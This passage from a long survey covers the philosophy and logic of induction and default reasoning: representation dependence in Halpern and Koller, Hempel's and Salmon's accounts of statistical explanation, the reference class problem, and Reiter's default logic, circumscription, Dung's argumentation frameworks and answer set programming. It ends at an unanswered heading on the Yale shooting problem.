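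Counting all worlds equally also fails to learn from samples. If 90 percent of the birds in a sample fly, the method still gives a bird outside the sample a 1/2 probability of flying. It is the same as Carnap's equal weights on state descriptions, which made every swan independent of every other. The same researchers had proposed a variant that does learn, which treats every underlying tendency to fly as equally likely.

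### Why no method can avoid it

Halpern and Koller asked whether a better method could avoid representation dependence. They defined an inference method broadly, as any procedure that takes a set of constraints on probabilities, keeps some or all of the distributions that satisfy them, and concludes whatever holds in every distribution it keeps. Maximum entropy typically keeps one distribution, while logical deduction keeps them all.

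A translation replaces each statement in one vocabulary with a statement in another, preserving "and", "or" and "not". It is faithful if one statement entails another after translation exactly when it did before, so it adds no facts. A method is representation independent if its conclusions stay the same under every faithful translation. The theorem also assumes that the method works for vocabularies of different sizes and for combinations of them.

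The theorem shows that if the premises state only facts, and no probabilities between 0 and 1, a representation-independent method can conclude almost nothing beyond what logic entails. It assigns probability 1 to statements that follow from the premises and 0 to statements that contradict them. For any other statement, it can conclude at most that the probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

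In the color example, suppose that without any evidence the method gives "colorful" some probability α strictly between 0 and 1, and that faithful translation doesn't change its answers. We can translate "colorful" as "red", so red must also have probability α, and the same is true of blue and green. But we can also translate "colorful" as "red or blue or green", which must again have probability α. If an object can have only one color, this probability is 3α, which cannot equal α. Giving a range instead of a number doesn't help. If the method puts the probability above 1/10, we can translate "colorful" into each of ten mutually exclusive colors, and their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

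When premises state probabilities, a representation-independent method can do slightly more than deduce. Halpern and Koller describe one that turns "the probability is at least 1/4" into "the probability is at least 1/3" and otherwise only deduces. This rule isn't useful, but it shows that the theorem doesn't hold for all premises, contrary to an earlier version of their paper. To get a result for all premises, they need a stronger requirement, which they call robustness. A method is robust if its conclusions in the old vocabulary never change when we add a statement that links that vocabulary to a new one but implies nothing new about the old one. Under mild assumptions about which premises a method accepts, every robust method is essentially deduction.

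They also prove that no representation-independent method can treat unrelated matters as independent by default. Suppose we know that a coin lands heads with probability 1/2, and the method presumes that the coin is independent of tomorrow's weather. The probability that the two "match", meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain, is then 1/2 however likely rain is. Now divide the heads cases into three parts and the tails cases into three parts, and pair each part of the heads cases with a different part of the tails cases. A faithful translation can turn "match" into any of the three pairs without changing what we know about heads, so a representation-independent method must give each pair probability 1/2. This is impossible, because the pairs exclude one another and their probabilities would add up to 3/2.

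ARC's presumption of independence is a default of this kind, so anyone who applies it also has to choose which quantities to treat as independent, unless a neural network supplies a privileged vocabulary.

One response is that vocabulary ought to matter, because people choose words that suit their subject and the choice carries information about it. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy with this, but they question whether two robots with different sensors, which have not yet observed anything, should disagree about the distance to a tree and change their estimates if they swap sensors. Their compromise requires the user to list the translations that should make no difference, such as replacing "colorful" with "red, blue or green" but not "red" with "sparrow". If the starting probabilities agree under the listed translations, the conclusions will still agree as information comes in. A method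 can also assume independence by default, provided that the listed translations don't mix terms it treats as independent.

### What could single out a vocabulary?

Carnap accepted that degrees of confirmation depend on language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he held that a statement of a degree of confirmation is true or false only within a linguistic framework that fixes the measure. Two people who get 3/4 and 3/5 in different frameworks therefore don't contradict each other, but they may still have to agree on a bet.

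In his last papers, Carnap reduced the arbitrariness by placing the predicates of each family in an attribute space, such as the space of colors, where each predicate covers a region. He divided the imaginary observations in proportion to the widths of the regions instead of equally. If red covers a third of the space and λ is 3, the probability of red after two red balls is (2 + 1)/(2 + 3) = 3/5, whether the language has one predicate for the rest, "not red", or two, "blue" and "green".

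This solves the problem of the colored balls but requires a way to measure width. If visible light runs from 400 to 700 nanometers and red is everything above 600, then red covers a third of the range by wavelength but only two-ninths by frequency, and physics uses both scales. The cube factory raises the same difficulty. Attribute spaces also exclude "grue", which is not a region of color space, but this is because Carnap chose to build the space from colors rather than from colors and dates.

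W. V. Quine and David Lewis looked to the world to decide which vocabulary induction should use. Quine held that we can project predicates that pick out natural kinds, and that natural selection gave people a sense of similarity that roughly tracks those kinds. Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others, so "green" is better than "grue" whatever language we speak. Quine's account gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity about food and predators, but much less about subatomic particles. Lewis's account may well be correct, but it does not tell an investigator in a new field which properties are natural. Chemists can rely on the elements as natural kinds because they have already done a great deal of induction.

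Solomonoff's method replaces the choice of vocabulary with the choice of a universal computer, and a theorem limits how much that choice matters. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first receives a suitable program. If that program is c binary digits long, the first computer gives any sequence at least 1/2^c of the weight that the second gives it. The constant c is the same for every sequence. If the truth is a computable pattern, choosing the less suitable computer therefore adds only a limited amount of error, however long the sequence continues. Someone whose computer initially favors "grue" will eventually predict green emeralds after observing them after t.

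This is the best formal answer to the problem, but it guarantees only that our mistakes will eventually stop mattering, and we can't use it to determine whether we have reached that point. The theorem puts no limit on c, and even if c is only 100, the weights can differ by a factor of about 10^30. For any finite body of evidence, someone could build a universal computer that strongly favors blue for the next emerald.

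The philosopher John Norton rejects the assumption behind all these methods that good inductions share a form. In *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, Norton (2002) observes that one instance is sometimes enough to establish a generalization, while in other cases many instances give it only slight support, although the inferences look alike. His material theory of induction explains the difference by facts about the subject. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius, we can infer that all samples do, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91 degrees, we can't infer the same about all wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, which don't depend on when someone first looks at the emerald.

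Norton's account fits the Halpern-Koller theorem well. A method needs extra information to conclude more than logic entails, and Norton wants that information stated as a premise instead of hidden in the choice of words. The main objection is that these premises are themselves generalizations. Chemists learned that samples of an element share a melting point by testing samples, and that inference also depended on background facts. Norton replies that facts across the sciences support one another, without a universal rule to justify them. A program could still calculate how strongly the samples of bismuth support the generalization, but only after someone supplied the relevant chemistry.

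## When does a statistical law explain a single event?

To explain why a piece of bismuth melted, a chemist can cite its melting point, a law with no known exceptions. A doctor often knows only that most patients with a given infection recover after a certain treatment. Carl Hempel asked how this weaker kind of law can explain one patient's recovery. He gave a first answer in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) and developed it in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965).

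Hempel thought that an explanation is an argument showing that we should have expected the event. In the deductive kind, the premises include a law without exceptions and guarantee the conclusion. For example, all sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow, and this crystal is a sodium salt, so it turned the flame yellow. An inductive-statistical explanation has a similar form but a weaker link:

1. The probability that an F is G is r, where r is close to 1.
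2. The individual i is F.
3. Therefore, with probability r, i is G.

The number r has two meanings here. In the first line it is a long-run frequency among things that are F, and in the third it is how strongly the premises support the conclusion, which is the kind of probability Carnap tried to define. Hempel insisted that "with probability r" describes the link between premises and conclusion and is not part of the conclusion, so "Jones will almost certainly recover" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the evidence.

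### Two true explanations with opposite conclusions

In Hempel's main example, a patient named John Jones takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that 1,000 such patients take penicillin and 950 recover. Fifty of the 1,000 have a strain that resists penicillin, and only 5 of those 50 recover. Jones has the resistant strain. We can now give two arguments:

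- 95 percent of patients who take penicillin recover, and Jones took penicillin. Therefore, with probability 0.95, Jones recovers.
- 90 percent of patients who take penicillin for a resistant strain do not recover, and Jones is one of them. Therefore, with probability 0.9, Jones does not recover.

Two statistical explanations can have only true premises and still support contradictory conclusions. Hempel called this the ambiguity of statistical explanation. Deductive explanations cannot be ambiguous in this way, because true premises would then guarantee contradictory conclusions.

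One repair is to explain only events that we know happened, which leaves at most one argument of each pair. Hempel adopted this condition in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968) but thought it was not enough. If Jones recovers, we cite the first argument, but if he had not, we would have cited the second just as readily. So neither argument shows that we should have expected what happened.

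### Maximal specificity

In 1962 Hempel turned to Carnap's requirement of total evidence, under which anyone applying inductive logic must use everything they know. But once we know that Jones recovered, his recovery has probability 1 on our total evidence, whatever explains it. Hempel later concluded that he had confused the question of why Jones recovered with the question of how strongly we should believe that he did, and that total evidence settles only the second.

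His 1965 replacement was the requirement of maximal specificity. Let K be the set of all statements that people accept at the time. An argument that puts i in class F and gives G probability r is acceptable only if it meets this condition:

If K places i in a subclass of F, then K also contains a law giving the probability of G in that subclass. That probability equals r, unless the law follows from the mathematics of probability alone.

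The exception is needed because K normally includes the fact we want to explain. If Jones recovered, he belongs to the class of penicillin patients who recovered, and the probability of recovery in that class is trivially 1.

If a laboratory identifies Jones's strain, K places him in a subclass where the probability of recovery is 0.1 instead of 0.95, so the first argument fails. The second argument passes, provided K contains no further information that changes this probability. Designers of default logics later wanted the same preference for more specific information.

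Further information about a case often doesn't change the probability of the outcome. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so after 7.64 days a 10-milligram sample will almost certainly have shrunk to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams. The sample's temperature and pressure don't affect this probability, so the explanation can leave them out. But if someone measured 2.7 milligrams an hour before the 7.64 days were up, the explanation no longer works, because such a large drop in an hour is very improbable.

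Hempel offered a short proof that two acceptable arguments can never conflict. Suppose one argument relies on i being in F, where G is highly probable, and the other relies on i being in H, where not-G is highly probable. Then i belongs to the overlap of F and H. If both arguments are acceptable, G and not-G must each have a probability close to 1 in the overlap, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to 1.

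Richard Grandy found that this proof fails when the probability in the overlap falls under the exception. Suppose a hospital has 91 patients in two wards, and 9 recover. Of the others, 1 is in ward A and 81 are in ward B. The class "in ward A or recovered" has 10 members, 9 of whom recovered. The class "in ward B or recovered" has 90 members, 81 of whom did not. If all we know about a patient is that they belong to both classes, the only narrower class we can put them in is the overlap, which contains only the patients who recovered. The probability of recovery there is 1 by mathematics alone, so the exception applies. Both arguments therefore pass, one concluding with probability 0.9 that the patient recovered and the other concluding with probability 0.9 that they did not.

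Hempel's 1968 revision counts a description of i as relevant only if it entails neither G nor not-G and K contains a law giving the probability of G for things that fit it. We get a maximally specific description by combining relevant descriptions until no more can be added without entailing G or not-G. There may be more than one such description. The probability r must equal the one K gives for every maximally specific description and for every relevant description narrower than F. In the hospital example, the two descriptions cannot be combined because together they entail recovery. Each is therefore maximally specific, and since they give recovery probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, neither argument meets the requirement.

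The revision also requires far fewer laws. The 1965 rule required one for every subclass to which we can assign Jones, such as penicillin patients born on a Tuesday. Under the new rule, the day of his birth matters only if K contains statistics about days of birth.

Hempel also restricted which classes a statistical law may mention, but he acknowledged that his conditions still allowed predicates like "grue". His example was the "fleagaroo jump", which is a flea's jump if someone examines it before 2000 and a kangaroo's jump otherwise. Maximal specificity can therefore be used to choose among classes only after a suitable vocabulary has been fixed by other means. J. Alberto Coffa pointed out that the 1968 proof assumes without justification that a maximally specific description always exists.

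### Relative to what we know

Under either version of the rule, the first argument about Jones is acceptable before the laboratory test and unacceptable after it, even though none of its premises has turned out to be false. Hempel called this the epistemic relativity of statistical explanation. People also need evidence before they accept a deductive explanation, but the truth of its premises doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so we can call the explanation itself true if its premises are. Hempel held that we can't call a statistical explanation true in this way, only acceptable relative to K.

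Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, argued that this amounts to denying that there are any statistical explanations. We can understand a "well-confirmed chair" as something we have good reason to believe is a chair, because we already know what a chair is. If there are no true statistical explanations, then "explanation relative to K" cannot mean an argument that we have good reason to believe is a true statistical explanation. Coffa found no other account in Hempel's work of why these arguments explain anything.

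In Coffa's own example, Jones is a Texan philosopher. Suppose that most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not. Under Hempel's rule, we use the rate among Texan philosophers, but only because we know so little about Jones. He may have been born at the moment a Chinese mandarin sneezed, and the rate may be different among Texan philosophers born at such moments. If there is always some further class like this, learning more about Jones can leave us with no explanation. Coffa wrote that because God "knows too much," He would have no statistical explanations.

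In *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, Wesley Salmon (1974) agreed with Coffa's point about God and concluded that Hempel had treated statistical explanations as defective deductive ones, perhaps because of an unstated belief in determinism.

Coffa's argument is strong when more knowledge would change the probability, as it probably would for Jones's infection. It is weaker for radon because, according to current physics, no further fact about an atom changes its chance of decaying, so even someone who knew everything could cite the decay law. This suggests that Hempel gave up too early on true statistical explanations. Coffa wanted to recover them by counting a fact as relevant only if a law of nature connects it to the outcome, which would exclude the mandarin's sneeze. But this requires an account of which connections are laws, and Coffa only sketched one.

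### Explaining improbable events

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, had already rejected the idea that an explanation must show that we should have expected the event. Suppose someone explains Jones's recovery from a cold by saying that he took vitamin C, and that almost all colds clear up within a week of taking it. The premises are true, the probability is high, and the argument passes the test of maximal specificity. But almost all colds clear up within a week without vitamin C too. This explanation has the same fault as the one about the man on birth control pills, and Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite something relevant to the event.

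A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). A class is homogeneous for B if no relevant factor divides it, counting only factors that we could in principle identify without first knowing the outcome. To explain why a member of A is B, we divide A by the relevant factors into homogeneous subclasses with different probabilities of B, then state which subclass the member belongs to. The explanation is a list of relevant facts rather than an argument, so the final probability need not be high.

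If the strain is the only relevant factor in the penicillin example, the probability of recovery is 0.1 with the resistant strain and about 0.995 without it. If Jones has the resistant strain and recovers, Hempel's account has no explanation for it, because 0.1 is not close to 1. For Salmon, the strain and its 10 percent recovery rate fully explain the recovery.

An explanation can even lower the probability of the event. Suppose a game uses two coins equally often. One lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so a toss has a 0.5 probability of heads. If a toss lands heads and we learn that it was made with the second coin, the probability of heads falls to 0.1. Salmon held that this information explains the result as fully as anything could. Doctors explain some improbable events in this way. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, and few of them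 do, yet syphilis is the accepted explanation.

Salmon also measured how mixed a class is by taking four times the variance of the probabilities in its subclasses. The result is 0 for a homogeneous class, 0.64 for the two coins, and 1 for an equal mixture of two-headed and two-tailed coins. ARC needs a comparable measure of how much a heuristic argument explains.

A drawback of Salmon's account is that the same division into strains explains Jones's recovery if he recovers and his failure to recover if he does not, which is what Hempel wanted to avoid. This seems acceptable if the outcome really is a matter of chance, since no further fact could distinguish the two cases.

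A more serious difficulty is that statistical relevance is not the same as causation. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm without causing it. Salmon dealt with this case by noting that once we know the air pressure over the region has dropped, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability. But this test does not handle a case Coffa discusses, in which dynamite destroys a bridge a fraction of a second before an atom bomb explodes over it. Every bridge under an exploding atom bomb collapses, with or without dynamite, so among such bridges the dynamite is statistically irrelevant, even though it destroyed this one.

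It is also impossible to check that a class is homogeneous, because homogeneity is a condition on every possible way of dividing the data, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that such a condition cannot be verified with finite data and computation. In practice a doctor has to use a class that nobody yet knows how to divide, so the choice depends on current knowledge as much as it does for Hempel's doctor. But if Salmon is right, there is a fact about whether the class is homogeneous, and the doctor may be mistaken about it.

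### The reference class problem

Coffa thought that Hempel had run into an older difficulty, the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes with different statistics, and we have to choose which class to use. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies in classes, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. As Salmon observes, the rule's two aims, narrowness and reliability, conflict. To estimate whether a man will live another ten years, we would like the survival rate for 42-year-old American steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable figure. Reichenbach accepted that the rule does not always give a single answer and left the choice partly to practical needs.

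Salmon's rule, to use the broadest homogeneous class, does not always give one answer either. He imagined a series of draws from an urn in which red comes up on a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three-quarters of the even-numbered ones. Both classes may be homogeneous. The second draw belongs to both, and since 2 is the only even prime, their overlap is too small to have a frequency of its own.

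The philosopher Henry Kyburg allowed for unreliable statistics by stating frequencies as intervals. Suppose we know that between 94 and 96 percent of all penicillin patients recover, and that between 60 and 100 percent of those over eighty do. The second interval contains the first, so the figures don't conflict, and Kyburg's rules use the more precise one even for an eighty-five-year-old. If the figure for patients over eighty were between 40 and 60 percent, the two would conflict, and the rules would use the figure for patients over eighty because they are the narrower class. When the figures for two classes conflict and neither class contains the other, later versions of the system return an interval wide enough to cover both figures, which is sometimes too vague to be useful.

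Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies doesn't avoid the problem, because the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it. On Carnap's interpretation, for example, the probability that Jones recovers depends on which evidence we condition on. Even if we use all the evidence, it still depends on the measure and the vocabulary. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that a doctor who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

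*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for any one individual. A hospital can therefore improve its forecasts for thousands of patients without establishing which class is right for Jones.

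## How can a logic allow conclusions to be withdrawn?

Hempel's doctor reasoned from recovery rates, but nobody has collected statistics for most everyday beliefs. We expect a parked car to be where we left it until we hear that a tow truck came by. In the 1970s, AI researchers began looking for logics that would let a computer withdraw conclusions in this way. Papers in a 1980 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* presented three: default logic, circumscription and a forerunner of autoepistemic logic. According to Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, these papers did more than any others to make nonmonotonic reasoning a field of its own.

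### Common sense written as sentences

The project goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, whose *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker. It would store facts as sentences in a formal language and decide what to do by deducing consequences from them. People could improve its behavior by giving it new facts, without knowing how it worked.

Ten years later, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted to prove that one person could reach another by looking up a telephone number and dialing it. The proof worked only after they added the hypothesis that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts that can change, they might need m × n such statements. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts could need 100,000,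 nearly all of the form "painting the box does not move the cube". The frame problem is how to express that an action leaves almost everything unchanged without listing each unchanged fact.

A related difficulty is listing everything an action requires. The call may fail because someone tore the page out of the telephone book, the caller is blind, or the telephone system is out of order. We can add each exception to the rule, but we can always think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

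Probabilities were an obvious alternative, and McCarthy and Hayes agreed that a program would eventually need to reason about the probabilities of events. But they objected to attaching a number to every sentence, because people don't usually have the information to supply them. They instead sketched a rule for concluding that something probably holds if it normally holds and is consistent with everything stated so far.

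Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) applied a similar idea to the frame problem, following a 1972 proposal by Erik Sandewall. It replaces the thousands of statements with a single rule: whatever held before an action still holds afterwards, unless we can deduce otherwise. This seemed to solve the problem until the Yale shooting problem showed that such rules can also permit unintended conclusions.

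### Default rules and extensions

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, worked out the logic in full in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), which became one of the three papers of 1980. A default rule has three parts:

A : B / C

The rule "A : B / C" allows us to conclude C if we believe A, and B is consistent with what we believe. "Birds normally fly" becomes "Tweety is a bird : Tweety flies / Tweety flies", with a similar rule for every other individual.

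The difficult part is the word "consistent". B has to be consistent with everything we end up believing, including the conclusions of other default rules. But what we end up believing depends on which rules we apply. Reiter dealt with this circularity by defining a test for a finished set of beliefs. In the version that Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) give in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, the test amounts to four steps:

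1. Guess a set of beliefs, E.
2. Discard every default rule whose B contradicts E.
3. Starting from the known facts, derive everything that follows by deduction and by the remaining rules, which we now treat as ordinary rules of the form "from A, infer C".
4. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

If Γ(S) is the result of steps 2 and 3 when the guess is S, then an extension is a set E for which Γ(E) = E, called a fixed point of Γ. The two sets must be equal because otherwise E would leave out a conclusion that the rules permit or include a belief that nothing supports.

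Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. If we guess that E contains only this fact and its logical consequences, step 2 keeps the default rule and step 3 produces "Tweety flies". The guess fails because "Tweety flies" is not in E. If we instead guess that E contains "Tweety is a bird", "Tweety flies" and their logical consequences, step 3 produces exactly E, so E is an extension, and it is the only one.

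If we now add the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, any guess that includes "Tweety flies" contradicts itself. Step 2 then eliminates the default rule, and the guess fails in step 4. The only extension contains "Tweety does not fly". We have withdrawn the old conclusion without deleting any fact or rule.

### Two extensions, or none

The standard example of conflicting defaults is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If we guess that Nixon was a pacifist, this eliminates the rule about Republicans, and the rule about Quakers then reproduces the guess. The opposite guess succeeds in the same way, so there are two extensions.

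There are two common ways to draw conclusions from several extensions. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what is in all of them, and so has no opinion on whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts anything that is in at least one. Credulous conclusions can contradict each other, so they are best understood as possibilities. Oddly, a skeptical reasoner can accept a conclusion but none of the reasons for it. If pacifists and non-pacifists are both normally active in politics, "Nixon was active in politics" is in both extensions, so the skeptic accepts it without accepting either that he was a pacifist or that he was not.

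In 1978 Reiter had called it "clearly unacceptable" for the conclusions to depend on the order in which we apply the rules. They do in the Nixon diamond, because applying either rule first blocks the other. His finished logic keeps both outcomes as separate extensions instead of requiring a single answer.

This is reasonable for Nixon, because nothing in the example favors one rule over the other, but less so when one rule is more specific. If we replace "no penguin flies" with a second default, "penguins normally don't fly", the theory has two extensions, and Tweety the penguin flies in one of them. Default logic lacks the preference for narrower classes that Hempel built into maximal specificity and that random worlds gets from counting. Whoever writes the rules has to supply it, for instance by changing the B of the first rule to "Tweety flies and is not a penguin".

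Some sets of rules have no extension. Suppose all we know about a door is the rule "if it is consistent to believe that the door is unlocked, conclude that it is locked". If our guess leaves out "the door is locked", the rule applies and adds it. If our guess includes it, the rule doesn't apply and nothing else supports the belief, so neither guess is an extension. Because the test applies to the whole set of beliefs, adding this rule to the facts about Tweety also removes the extension in which Tweety flies.

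Reiter showed that this cannot happen with normal defaults, in which B and C are the same statement, as in the rules about birds and Quakers. If we go through the rules in some order and apply each one whose conclusion is still consistent, we always get an extension. Adding more normal defaults can add conclusions to an extension but never removes any. But the repair for penguins uses a rule that is not normal, so this guarantee no longer holds when we use it.

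### Circumscription

McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) takes a different approach, in which a reasoner assumes that the world is as normal as the facts allow. McCarthy introduces it with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines someone who suggests crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream and, when told the real solution, objects that the boat might have a leak. Deduction from the text of the puzzle cannot rule out the bridge or the leak.

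Circumscription adds the assumption that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. If A(P) stands for the facts, which mention a property P, then circumscribing P gives

A(P) and there is no p such that A(p) and p < P,

where p < P means that p applies to some of the things that P applies to, but not all, and to nothing else. For example, if all we know about blocks is that A is one, we conclude that A is the only block. If we know only that A or B is a block, we conclude that exactly one of them is and that there are no others.

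To express default rules, we circumscribe abnormality. "Birds fly" becomes "every bird that is not abnormal flies". In *Defaults*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example of two birds, Tweety and Chilly, where we know that Chilly doesn't fly. We can deduce that Chilly is abnormal, but not that Tweety flies, because the facts also fit a situation in which both birds are abnormal. Circumscription discards that situation because the facts fit another in which only Chilly is abnormal. Tweety flies in every remaining situation, so we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety doesn't fly either, we withdraw that conclusion and accept that both birds are abnormal, because the new facts rule out the situation we preferred.

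The user also has to choose what may vary when minimizing abnormality. In this example, we have to let the set of flying birds vary. If we compare only situations in which the same birds fly, a situation where Tweety is abnormal and stays on the ground can still be minimally abnormal, so we cannot conclude that Tweety flies.

The Nixon diamond needs one kind of abnormality for Quakers and another for Republicans. Nixon must be abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican, and neither situation is better than the other. Circumscription yields only conclusions that hold in all the best situations, so it doesn't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist. If "penguins normally don't fly" is a default, it also doesn't settle whether Tweety the penguin flies, unless the user gives that default priority over "birds normally fly". McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense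 Knowledge* (1986) includes a version with priorities and minimizes abnormality to address the frame problem.

The solver of a puzzle can rely on there being no bridge, because by convention a puzzle mentions everything relevant. But McCarthy did not claim that such conclusions are always safe to act on. Someone who met six such people at a real river should treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. McCarthy also thought that probabilities would not remove the need for this kind of reasoning, because we think of the normal case first and usually never consider the bridge or the sea monster.

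### Reasoning about one's own beliefs

Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, from the mid-1980s, formalizes a third kind of reasoning. For example, I may believe that I have no older brother because I would know if I had one. The logic adds a symbol K, where KA means "I believe A". "Professors normally teach" becomes "if I believe that Jones is a professor, and I don't believe that she doesn't teach, then she teaches". An acceptable set of beliefs, called an expansion, contains exactly what follows from the initial assumptions together with KA for every A in the set and "not KA" for every A outside it. Autoepistemic logic works like default logic in simple cases, but it also allows beliefs that support themselves. Brewka and colleagues give the assumption "if I believe p, then p", which has two expansions. In one of them, the reasoner believes p only because the reasoner believes it. Default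 logic excludes such beliefs because step 3 has to derive everything from the facts.

### What the consistency check costs

These logics turned out to be harder to compute with than ordinary deduction, even though people use defaults to reach conclusions quickly. First-order logic is semi-decidable, which means that if a statement follows from the premises, a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one. If the statement does not follow, the program may search forever. To apply a default rule, we have to know that no proof of the opposite of B exists, and a search that has found nothing so far cannot establish this. First-order default logic is therefore not even semi-decidable, and no program can confirm every conclusion that follows from the facts and default rules. First-order autoepistemic logic and circumscription have the same problem.

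Propositional logic, which has no "all" or "some", avoids this problem because a program can check every combination of true and false values. But 50 default rules still give 2^50, or about 10^15, sets of rules that we might apply, and testing each set requires consistency checks that may themselves be hard.

In 1992 the computer scientist Georg Gottlob determined how hard these problems are. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, such as an assignment of true and false that is supposed to satisfy a formula. Deciding whether an extension exists, or whether a statement is in at least one extension, belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where even checking a proposed solution can require solving NP problems. Deciding whether a statement is in every extension is equally hard, since it means ruling out any extension that lacks the statement.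 These problems have the same complexity in Moore's logic.

Brewka and colleagues explain that the two sources of difficulty are independent. Even if we could check consistency instantly, we would still have to search for the right set of rules, and no fast method for that is known. Examining only the rules that seem relevant to a question is also hard, because a seemingly unrelated rule, like the one about the locked door, may eliminate every extension. However, default rules can express some bodies of knowledge in exponentially less space than classical logic needs.

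### Arguments that attack each other

John Pollock started from the reasons people give and asked how one reason defeats another. Suppose a vase looks red, so we conclude that it is red. A daylight photograph showing that the vase is white is a rebutting defeater. If we learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the vase, that is an undercutting defeater, because the vase would look red whatever its color.

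Normal defaults can represent only rebutting defeaters. The rule "the vase looks red : it is red / it is red" is blocked only if we can derive that the vase is not red, and we can't derive that from the lamp. To account for the lamp, whoever writes the rule has to foresee it and mention it in B, which brings back the qualification problem. Pollock instead treated "this reason is unreliable here" as a conclusion that other arguments can support.

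In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how much we can work out from the pattern of attacks alone, ignoring what the arguments are about. Take these four:

- a: The vase looks red, so it is red.
- b: A red lamp is shining on the vase, so its appearance is no guide to its color.
- c: The guard says that the lamp is broken, so it is not shining.
- d: The electrician says that the lamp works, so it is not broken.

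Argument b attacks a, and c attacks b. Arguments c and d attack each other:

d ⇄ c → b → a

If we leave out d for now, nothing attacks c, so we accept c. Since c defeats b, the only attacker of a, we accept a as well. This procedure starts with the unattacked arguments and repeatedly adds those that the accepted set defends. Dung called the resulting set the grounded extension. There is always exactly one, and a program can find it quickly.

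Once we add d, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. We can also look for sets with no internal attacks that counterattack every argument attacking a member. The largest such sets are called preferred extensions. The two here are {a, c}, for someone who believes the guard, and {b, d}, for someone who believes the electrician. In the second set, d defends b by attacking c. As in the Nixon diamond, a skeptic has no opinion, here about the vase.

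Both preferred extensions also attack every argument outside themselves, which makes them what Dung calls stable. A stable extension may not exist. If the only argument attacks itself, for example, we cannot accept it, and nothing else defeats it, so the only preferred extension is the empty set, which is not stable. Dung proved that Reiter's extensions correspond to stable extensions of a suitable set of arguments, which explains why a theory in default logic sometimes has no extension.

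Dung's framework takes the arguments and the attacks between them as given, and in its basic form all attacks are equally strong. If the guard is usually right and the electrician usually wrong, someone has to add that information. A heuristic estimator, whose output is a number, would also need a way to determine how much each argument should change the estimate.

### Answer set programming

Answer set programming, the most widely used descendant of these logics, is based on a definition that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1988. A program consists of rules such as "X flies if X is a bird and we cannot derive that X is abnormal". Its solutions, called answer sets or stable models, have to pass the same test as Reiter's extensions. We guess a set, use it to decide which rules apply, and check whether those rules reproduce it.

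The gain in speed comes from restricting the language. Rules contain simple statements instead of arbitrary formulas, and the variables usually range over a finite list of objects. The solver only has to look up whether "Tweety is abnormal" is in the guess. If no rule has "or" in its conclusion, then once the solver has replaced the variables with objects, finding an answer set is an NP problem, one level below default logic in the polynomial hierarchy.

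Answer set programming also uses the two features that were awkward in default logic. A university can write its exam timetabling problem as a program in which each answer set is one possible timetable, so several extensions give it several timetables to choose from. To forbid clashes, the programmer can write "if two exams clash and we cannot derive p, then p", where p appears nowhere else. This rule works like the one about the locked door. It eliminates every candidate timetable in which two exams clash and has no effect on the others.

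Spack, a program that supercomputing centers use to install scientific software, uses this method. Each package works only with certain versions of other packages, and Spack has to find a combination that satisfies all the requirements. Its earlier algorithm made one choice at a time and could report failure even when a valid combination existed. Since 2021, Spack's default solver has been clingo, an answer set solver from the University of Potsdam, and it remains the default in version 1.0, released in 2025.

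In 2023 Adam Ishay, Zhun Yang and Joohyung Lee combined these solvers with language models, which translated logic puzzles from English into answer set programs. Most of the models' errors were easy for a person to correct. Such translation removes some of the labor of writing rules, which the advice taker would have needed in enormous numbers. But puzzles and package managers avoid much of the qualification problem, because everything relevant is in the puzzle's text or the package list.

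## Why did these logics fail on the Yale shooting problem?

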